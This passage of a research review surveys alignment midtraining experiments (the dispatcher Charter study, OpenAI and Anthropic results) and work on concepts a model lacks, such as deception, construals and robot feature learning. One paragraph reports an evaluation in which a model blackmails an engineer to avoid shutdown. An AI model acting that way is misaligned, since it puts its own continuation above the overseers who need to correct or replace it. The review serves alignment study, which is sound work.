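A team at Google DeepMind tried documents about intended values on a much more capable model, Gemini 3 Flash. They listed desirable traits, then generated forum threads, emails and research papers about a world in which Gemini had those traits, as well as chats in which the assistant displayed them. They tested the model in situations unlike the chats. In one test, the model played a therapist whose client pressed it over many turns to endorse a delusion. In another, an auditing model spent five turns trying to make it violate a trait.

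Fine-tuning on the chats improved results on all four safety tests. Training on the documents improved most of them, often adding to the gain from the chats, but the team worked on the documents for many weeks before getting a positive result. Early versions often damaged the model's general abilities. Models trained on these versions could also name the desired traits when asked but did not reliably show them in conversation.

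The team suggests that narrow data can teach a cruder lesson than the developer intends. If every document has the form "in situation X, Gemini does Y", a model can reduce its loss by learning that Gemini always does Y. Similarly, one model trained on chats that showed it asking for clarification of vague requests learned to ask for clarification of "What is 1+1?" Each example was reasonable, but the set contained too few cases where the right response was just to answer. So the documents, like the fine-tuning examples, can be ambiguous.

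### When a few examples favour the rival

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of the method's limits in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. The dispatcher can follow the Charter, a set of fairness rules that never mentions price, or choose the cheapest crew to maximise profit. Because the researchers generated every voyage by computer, they could control whether the two motives led to the same choice.

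The researchers' main model was GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters. They trained one copy on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the Charter, another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit, and a third on unrelated text. After general instruction tuning, they trained every copy on 8,192 assignments. In the ambiguous version, following the Charter and maximising profit favoured the same crew every time. In two other versions, the researchers replaced 164 assignments, or 2%, with ones where the two motives favoured different crews and the answer followed one of them. The table shows the choices on new voyages where the motives favoured different crews, with the share for the Charter's crew first and the cheapest crew second.

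| Documents | All examples ambiguous | 2% favour the Charter | 2% favour profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% / 7% | 92% / 5% | 13% / 82% |
| Unrelated | 37% / 55% | 77% / 9% | 5% / 92% |
| Profit | 5% / 92% | 38% / 46% | 0% / 62% |

(The remaining answers named another crew or were unreadable, as 38% were in the bottom right cell.)

The documents almost completely determined the motive when the examples were ambiguous. With 164 opposing examples, the Charter model's rate of following the Charter fell from 90% to 13%, and the profit model's rate of choosing the cheapest crew fell from 92% to 46%. Using a billion tokens about the Charter instead of 190 million raised the Charter model's rate only from 13% to 17%.

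Baines and colleagues describe both preferences as reversed, but the profit model still chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than the Charter's crew. The model trained on unrelated text chose the cheapest crew only 9% of the time after the same fine-tuning, so the profit documents had a considerable effect. In the other direction, documents about the Charter added just 8 points. Smaller Gemma models mostly showed little resistance in either direction. The researchers trained most versions only once, so the exact size of any one difference is uncertain.

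The figure of 2% makes the opposing evidence sound weaker than it was. The other 98% of the examples fit both motives, so every example that distinguished them favoured the rival. The description-length account from earlier in this report gives a rough idea of the consequences. Suppose a model keeps the Charter rule and treats the profitable choices as exceptions. At best, it gives the rule's answer a probability of 98% and the exception 2%. The cost of the labels is then

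8,028 × 0.029 bits + 164 × 5.64 bits ≈ 1,160 bits

The profit rule fits all 8,192 assignments without exceptions, so it needs no extra bits to encode the labels. On this account, the Charter rule would be favoured only if the documents made its description at least 1,160 bits shorter than the profit rule's. If all the examples are ambiguous, neither rule needs exceptions, and even a one-bit advantage would be enough. Gradient descent doesn't carry out this calculation, but the calculation helps explain why the same documents can seem so much more powerful in one column than in another.

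Baines and colleagues tested a more balanced mixture, in which 80% of the assignments were ambiguous, 10% favoured the Charter and 10% favoured profit. This mixture also removed most of the documents' benefit, even though its examples did not favour either motive overall.

A developer who tested the Charter model only by asking about its values would have missed the change in its conduct. After training on the opposing examples, the model knew the Charter's clauses as well as the Charter model that had not trained on them, recited them as readily, and was about as likely to say that rules should come before profit.

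### Repeating the original experiments

Baines and colleagues also repeated the cheese experiment, as closely as the published materials allowed, on six models. They looked for an effect that depends on the combination of documents and cheese chats, which they measured as

interaction = both − chats only − documents only + neither

Suppose a model favours affordable things 40% of the time with neither the documents nor the chats, 55% with only the documents and 45% with only the chats. If it reaches 60% with both, the interaction is 60 − 45 − 55 + 40 = 0. The documents add 15 points with or without the chats, so they haven't changed what the model learns from the chats. If the model reaches 75% with both, the interaction is 15 points, and the documents have changed how it generalises from cheese.

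The repetition tested six models on two values. Of the twelve interactions, seven were positive, one of them only marginally, and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama's interaction was 16 points for pro-American values but slightly negative for affordability. Documents about a value often made models express it more whether or not they had trained on the cheese chats. This weakens the original interpretation, because teaching a value directly is different from determining how a model interprets ambiguous examples. But the repetition used only one training run per version and sampled answers differently, so it doesn't refute the original result.

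The method did better in a repeat of the experiment on the email agent. When none of the examples contradicted the spec, Qwen2.5 took harmful actions in 6% of cases after training on the documents and the good examples. When 2% of the examples contradicted the spec, the rate was 31%, compared with 65% for a model that had not trained on the documents. At 20%, the rate for the document-trained model was back to that of the original instruction-tuned model. Qwen3 returned to its original rate only at 80%.

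So the documents did give protection here, though less than Li and colleagues had reported. While 2% of the examples opposed the spec, the other 98% supported it, unlike the ambiguous examples in the dispatch experiment. By the bit count above, the 2% should therefore have changed little. The rise from 6% to 31% suggests that a few bad examples can have an effect well out of proportion to their share of the data, as in emergent misalignment.

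### Rules that appear only in the documents

The method is appealing mainly because no developer can demonstrate the right behaviour in every situation. Baines and colleagues tested whether it works for behaviour that isn't demonstrated by leaving two of the Charter's seven crew-choice rules out of the fine-tuning examples. One of the two disqualifies a crew that has already made three voyages that week. Every example now followed the Charter, so the evidence no longer conflicted.

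All the models learned the five demonstrated rules, whether or not they had trained on the documents. On voyages decided by the other two rules, GLM-4.5-Air followed the Charter 53% of the time if it had trained on the documents and 19% if it had not. For a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, the rates were 37% and 26%. The documents alone produced these gains, but even GLM-4.5-Air still broke the two rules about half the time, so it hadn't learned them reliably.

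Many of the documents contained worked examples, in which a dispatcher applied the rules to particular crews. When the researchers replaced the worked examples of the two missing rules with general descriptions of the same length, the gains shrank in both models. They also tested a smaller Gemma model with ambiguous fine-tuning. When the motives disagreed, it followed the Charter 65% of the time with the usual documents, 37% with all worked examples removed and only descriptions left, and 22% with no documents about the Charter. Much of the documents' effect may therefore come from demonstrations that happen to be in documents instead of chats.

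The failure was more surprising in a second invented setting, where fine-tuning on some rules weakened the others even though none of the examples contradicted them. The models trained first on documents about "Python 4", a fictional programming language with eight unusual rules, and then on code that demonstrated only four of them. Before this fine-tuning on code, GLM-4.5-Air applied the other four rules in 75% of targeted tests. After 1,024 examples, it applied them in 50%. In a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters, the rate fell from 48% to 9%.

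### Reinforcement learning and reasoning

The experiments above used supervised fine-tuning. Baines and colleagues compared it with reinforcement learning in a Gemma 4 model. They added the weight changes from midtraining to the public instruction-tuned version. After supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous assignments, the documents' advantage over unrelated text was 34 percentage points in the paper's main text but 20 in its full table of results. After reinforcement learning on the same kind of task without written reasoning, the advantage was only 8 points, and all the models chose profit slightly more than half the time.

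Both motives earned the same reward on this task, so the outcome may have depended on how often the model acted on each one beforehand, as in the earlier account of reinforcement learning. Before this training, even the model with the Charter documents chose the cheapest crew somewhat more often than the Charter's, 32% to 26%.

When the model could reason before answering, the documents initially gave a moderate advantage, which shrank slightly during reinforcement learning. The model often used ideas from the Charter in its reasoning, and sometimes quoted it, but still chose the cheapest crew.

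OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a similar loss in a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. OpenAI trained one copy on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI, another on a similar amount about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. It then gave all three supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and similar tasks, with no safety training.

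The effects of the documents tended to disappear after this reasoning training. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three models still ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller than in the original study. On most tests with realistic conversations, the model trained on good examples and the model trained on bad ones behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as the third. In tests where they acted as agents, the three were indistinguishable on average. OpenAI suggests that making alignment a prominent topic may have helped, whether the AI in the documents behaved well or badly. The company tested only one kind of document and notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

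Anthropic got a more encouraging result with different documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories about admirable AI systems. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% in a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The improvement persisted through reinforcement learning, which is strong evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't always erase what a model learns from documents. However, Anthropic's models also improved without the documents as training went on.

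Even ordinary instruction tuning can remove a value. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, taught a small Llama model compassion for animals. A model trained on about 3,000 documents scored 77% on their test, against 40% for one trained on questions and answers with similar content, though the documents supplied about 27 times as many tokens on the subject. The advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning.

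### What might reconcile the results

The ambiguity of the later data explains most of the contrast between the cheese and dispatch experiments. Documents have the most influence when later training doesn't favour one option over another, as in the cheese experiment and the first column of the dispatch table. A developer who uses documents to fill such gaps has to check that the rest of the fine-tuning data doesn't contain even a few examples that consistently favour a rival value. This is hard to ensure because real preference data contain many cases in which raters reward agreement over accuracy.

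The documents also differed in content. Li and colleagues used texts about a spec and its reasons, Kutasov and colleagues combined a constitution with stories, and OpenAI used short fictional scenarios in which an AI chose one action over another. Such scenarios may teach the model which answer fits a certain kind of question without giving it a reason that applies elsewhere. The results on worked examples suggest that reasons alone aren't enough either, at least for precise rules. The best documents may need both reasons and examples, but no one has compared the three collections on the same model.

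Later training is probably the other main cause of the difference. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so no later training rewarded the values they described. Anthropic's usual training includes environments that reward harmless behavior, which could reinforce what the documents had taught. If this explains the difference, documents work best as preparation for training on the same values and are a poor replacement for it. A direct test would be to give OpenAI's three models the same safety training and check whether the ones trained on the documents learned more from it.

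In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) used documents to limit which properties of mixed training data a model generalised. This worked at 120 billion parameters but not reliably at 30 or 550 billion.

These experiments measure what models say and do, so they don't show how the documents change the models' internal features. Llama surely had a concept of affordability before it trained on any documents about cheese. The documents may have made that concept more extractable, or they may only have linked it to the assistant's own preferences. The second possibility would fit the finding that a few contrary examples can change a model's behavior without erasing its knowledge of the Charter, since fine-tuning would only have to break the link.

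## Can feedback teach a value whose concept the model has not formed?

Feedback can teach a value whose concept the model lacks only if training also builds that concept. This requires examples in which the concept affects people's judgements in a way that the model's existing features can't explain. Experiments in which the concept was missing are hard to find, and most of them involve planets, board games or robots.

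### A value that the features can't express

Suppose the true value of an answer is

value = helpfulness − 2 × deception

where each property counts as 1 or 0. A model represents helpfulness and confident tone, but not deception. A developer freezes these features and fits a weighted sum of them, plus a constant, to scores that people gave.

If every deceptive answer in the training data sounds confident and every honest one sounds tentative, the reward "helpfulness − 2 × confidence" fits the scores perfectly. It fails on new answers that break the pattern:

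| New answer (both helpful) | True value | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and confident | 1 | −1 |
| Deceptive and tentative | −1 | 1 |

The training error was zero, so it gave the developer no warning.

Now suppose that tone has nothing to do with deception and half of the answers are deceptive. The best available reward ignores tone and subtracts the average penalty for deception, which is 1, from every answer's score. Each deceptive answer then scores 1 too high and each honest one 1 too low, so the mean squared error is 1. More data would make the estimate of the average more precise, but the error would stay at 1.

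Most real cases probably lie between these two. If half of the answers are confident, half are deceptive, and tone matches deception 90% of the time, the best weight on confidence is −1.6 and the error falls to 0.36. A better substitute for the missing concept therefore makes the problem harder to notice and increases the penalty on honest answers that sound confident.

### When training can change the features

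Developers usually fine-tune the whole network, so it can build a feature for deception if the text contains enough information to detect it. The missing concept is then no longer a strict bound in the sense used for the diagonal network. But if tone and deception always coincide, the error is already zero, so gradient descent doesn't push the network to build a new feature. If they are independent, the remaining error does push it to build one, but that feature may be narrower than deception. For example, if all the deceptive answers misstate prices, the network could learn to detect wrong prices.

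Slow optimisation can also be a practical obstacle, as it was for the models that relearned biology filtered out of their training data. Reinforcement learning can combine existing skills, so it may be easier to build a concept such as deception, which combines what a speaker believes with what they say.

The closest experiment on a missing concept comes from physics. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, which follows Newton's law:

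force ∝ mass of planet × mass of sun / distance²

The model predicted forces poorly after training on 1% of the true forces in our solar system. The researchers also fine-tuned it on 10,000 simulated systems and searched for a formula that described its predictions. They found a different formula for each of five samples, and three of the formulas did not include distance. A comparison model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly did recover Newton's law.

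This comparison was somewhat unfair. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so a planet's own mass had almost no effect on its orbit, and the first model could hardly have worked out the masses from the positions. But the positions do reveal the distance to the sun, so the missing masses don't fully explain why the formulas lacked distance.

The same researchers trained models to predict the next move in the board game Othello, then fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board. Even when it got the board wrong, its reconstruction often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board. In all five architectures they tested, pretraining made models more likely to treat different boards alike when learning a new task. Pretraining seems to have preserved the distinctions needed for next-token prediction and blurred others.

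This is some of the most direct evidence that an objective can leave a concept incomplete. More fine-tuning might still complete the concept, since the tests used small datasets to reveal the models' default tendencies.

### When the person lacks the concept

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) studies the opposite case, in which the person lacks a concept that the machine has. Someone who doesn't know about bike lanes may stand in one. An observer who assumes that this person does know about them could conclude that the person wants to be hit by a bicycle.

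The setting is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a learner watches someone act and infers which rewards would explain the actions:

P(reward | actions) ∝ P(actions | reward) × P(reward)

The standard method assumes that the person plans with an accurate picture of the world. Rane and colleagues also infer the person's own, possibly simplified picture, which they call a construal:

P(reward, construal | actions) ∝ P(actions | reward, construal) × P(reward, construal)

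They tested this in mazes with a pink goal and a yellow one. Some walls had notches that a person could walk through. One simulated person preferred pink but overlooked the notches. This person reached pink in the first maze but settled for yellow in the other two, where the only way to pink was through a notch.

An example with invented numbers shows why the two methods disagree. Suppose that when both goals seem reachable, people choose the one they prefer 95% of the time, and when only one seems reachable, they go to that one.

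| Explanation | Probability of pink, yellow, yellow |
|---|---|
| Prefers pink, sees the notches | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.002 |
| Prefers yellow, sees the notches | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.045 |
| Prefers pink, overlooks them | 0.95 × 1 × 1 = 0.95 |
| Prefers yellow, overlooks them | 0.05 × 1 × 1 = 0.05 |

A learner that considers only the first two rows assigns a 95% probability to the person preferring yellow, while one that starts with all four rows equally likely assigns a 91% probability to the person preferring pink. Rane and colleagues' models differed in the same way. The standard model was confidently wrong in this case, while the joint model was right and did about as well as the standard one in other cases.

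This result depends on the first maze. Without it, the last two rows would both have a probability of 1, and the joint learner would lean towards yellow, at 65%. Joint inference needs some situations in which the person's blind spot makes no difference.

The researchers also asked 100 people to judge the same paths. In the difficult case, 70% correctly inferred the preference for pink, compared with at least 98% in the three other cases. People can therefore take account of what someone else has noticed, though the instructions told them that some walkers might miss the notches. Their judgements correlated more closely with the joint model (0.97) than with the standard one (0.76), but with only four cases, this difference is weak evidence.

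Rane and colleagues also give a mathematical limit on how much reward a learner can lose by ignoring construals:

loss ≤ γ × largest reward / (1 − γ)² × M

Here γ is the weight on future rewards, and M, which runs from 0 to 2, measures how far the person's expectations differ from what would really happen. If γ is 0.9 and the largest reward is 1, the formula limits the loss to 90 × M. But total reward then lies between −10 and 10, so the loss cannot exceed 20 anyway, and the formula adds nothing once M is above 0.22. Mistaking a notch for a wall gives an M of 2, so the mazes are better evidence than the formula for mistakes of this kind.

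Raters can have similar blind spots. A rater who doesn't notice that an answer is deceptive may approve it, and a learner that assumes the rater noticed will infer that people don't mind deception. Joint inference could correct this only if the learner can represent both deception and the possibility that raters miss it. In the maze experiments, the researchers supplied both construals by hand.

### Robots that ask for missing features

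Many robots learn a reward as a weighted sum of a few features that an engineer chose, so missing features are a familiar problem in robotics. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) points out that tracking uncertainty doesn't solve it, because a robot can weigh its hypotheses against one another without detecting that all of them are wrong. The paper proposes measuring how well any of the hypotheses explains what the person did.

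Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, turn this into a method for learning new features. They assume that

P(person's correction) ∝ e^(β × reward of the corrected motion)

and have the robot estimate β. A low β means that the correction makes little sense under the robot's current features. Suppose a user pushes the arm away from a laptop, and the robot has no feature for distance from the laptop. The robot then asks for "feature traces", in which the user starts with the arm above the laptop and moves it away. Each trace ranks all its positions from most to least of the feature. A trace with 39 positions therefore supplies 741 comparisons, and a small network learns the feature from these with the Bradley–Terry formula.

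In three tasks with a real robot arm, this method recovered the true reward more accurately than learning from complete demonstrations, regardless of the amount of data. Twelve volunteers new to the method also taught useful features in a simulator, although all had technical backgrounds and the researchers told them which features to teach. Bobu and colleagues warn that people may not know how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort, and many values are at least that abstract. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) extends the method by letting people move objects while the robot's motion stays fixed, so that it is clear which object matters.

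Detecting a missing feature would be harder with human ratings of text, because random noise in the ratings could also produce an error of 1 in the example with independent tone and deception. A developer could check whether different raters score the same answer similarly. If they agree and the model still can't predict their scores, a missing feature is more likely than noise. This check would fail if tone and deception always coincided, because the model would then predict the scores without error.

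A robot may also have the right feature but too little evidence about its weight. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider demonstrations in which the distance to a laptop varies widely. These could come from a user who doesn't care about the distance, or from one who cares but was concentrating on keeping a cup upright. Their robot looks for features that vary more than it would expect if the user were controlling them, tells the user which ones it is unsure about, and asks for new demonstrations. These questions recovered rewards better than random ones, but the method assumes that the feature is already on the robot's list.

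Language models can now supply missing features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses GPT-4o to turn a complaint such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" into code for a new feature. GPT-4o can also widen the feature to cover all electronics and remove features that no longer matter. In seven navigation tests, this method averaged between 0.91 and 1.00, where 0 is the worst possible behaviour and 1 is the best. A method that could only add features scored as low as 0.59.

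These results suggest that a model trained on text already has many of the everyday concepts behind people's corrections, so a sentence is enough to identify one. The approach fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences, which common sense predicts poorly.

### Would models form human concepts anyway?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth describes a deeper difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). People's values mostly concern things they infer rather than observe. For example, they want other people to be happy, not just look happy. They also care about the happiness of people they will never meet, though their own behaviour may never reveal that they care. The pointers problem is to find what, if anything, in the world or in an AI's model of it corresponds to the concepts in a person's model. Sometimes nothing does, as when someone cares about the happiness of ghosts.

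In one of Wentworth's examples, an AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank them. People rank a world low if they see a mass grave in its news, but they can't object to killings that the pictures leave out. The AI may learn that they prefer unreported killings. Forming a concept is therefore only part of the problem, since an AI with a good concept of killing could still learn "deaths that people find out about" instead.

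Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is a more hopeful view of that part. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) divides it into three claims:

- A short summary of most physical systems contains everything that matters far away from them. For a gas in a box, the volume, energy and number of molecules are enough.
- These summaries are the concepts that people use every day.
- Many different kinds of mind or machine learn roughly the same summaries.

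If this hypothesis is right, models should form many human concepts without feedback about values. The post set out a plan for testing the hypothesis but reported no results. *Natural Abstractions* (2023) later formalised proofs of several of the programme's theoretical results, but criticised its progress, methods and relevance to alignment.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, known for arguing that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, expects the opposite. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth quotes his description of AI as "utterly alien on a staggering scale" and gives a probability of about 10–20% that this view of AI's concepts is basically correct. Yudkowsky replies that an AI might well have a recognisable concept of electrons, because electrons are part of the environment it predicts. He expects larger differences in concepts that depend on the mind using them, such as "easy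 to understand", and thinks human values are largely of this kind.

One objection to Yudkowsky's view is that people are part of the environment too. A system that predicts what people do or write can benefit from representing what they want, even if it has no similar goals. This argument is especially strong for language models, whose training text describes the world in human terms. Linear probes that decode truth from base models support it, as does GPT-4o's skill at interpreting corrections. But this evidence can't show that the physical world alone would lead a model to form human concepts, because the training text already contains them. The partial convergence between vision and language models is better evidence that it would, though only at a coarse level.

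The orbit experiment is evidence against the hypothesis. This is surprising because force is the kind of physical concept that even Yudkowsky might expect an AI to share. However, the model was small and learned only from coordinates.

It is also hard to tell from conversation whether a model has the intended concept. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky et al., 2024) gives the example of a young child who thinks that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one containing the same amount. The child and an adult could agree that everyone should get an equal share and still disagree about which shares are equal. Similarly, a model could condemn deception in the same words as its developers but not count a misleading omission as deceptive. Asking a model to judge borderline cases therefore reveals more about its concept than asking it for a definition.

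Yudkowsky suspects that the larger disagreement is about whether machine learning can reliably direct an AI towards any intended goal, even if the AI has the right concept. Wentworth doesn't expect ordinary training to do this either. One of Wentworth's hopes is a technique called retargeting the search, in which researchers would find the intended concept inside the AI and make it the target of the AI's planning. Researchers would then not need feedback to identify the concept, but the AI would still need to have formed it.
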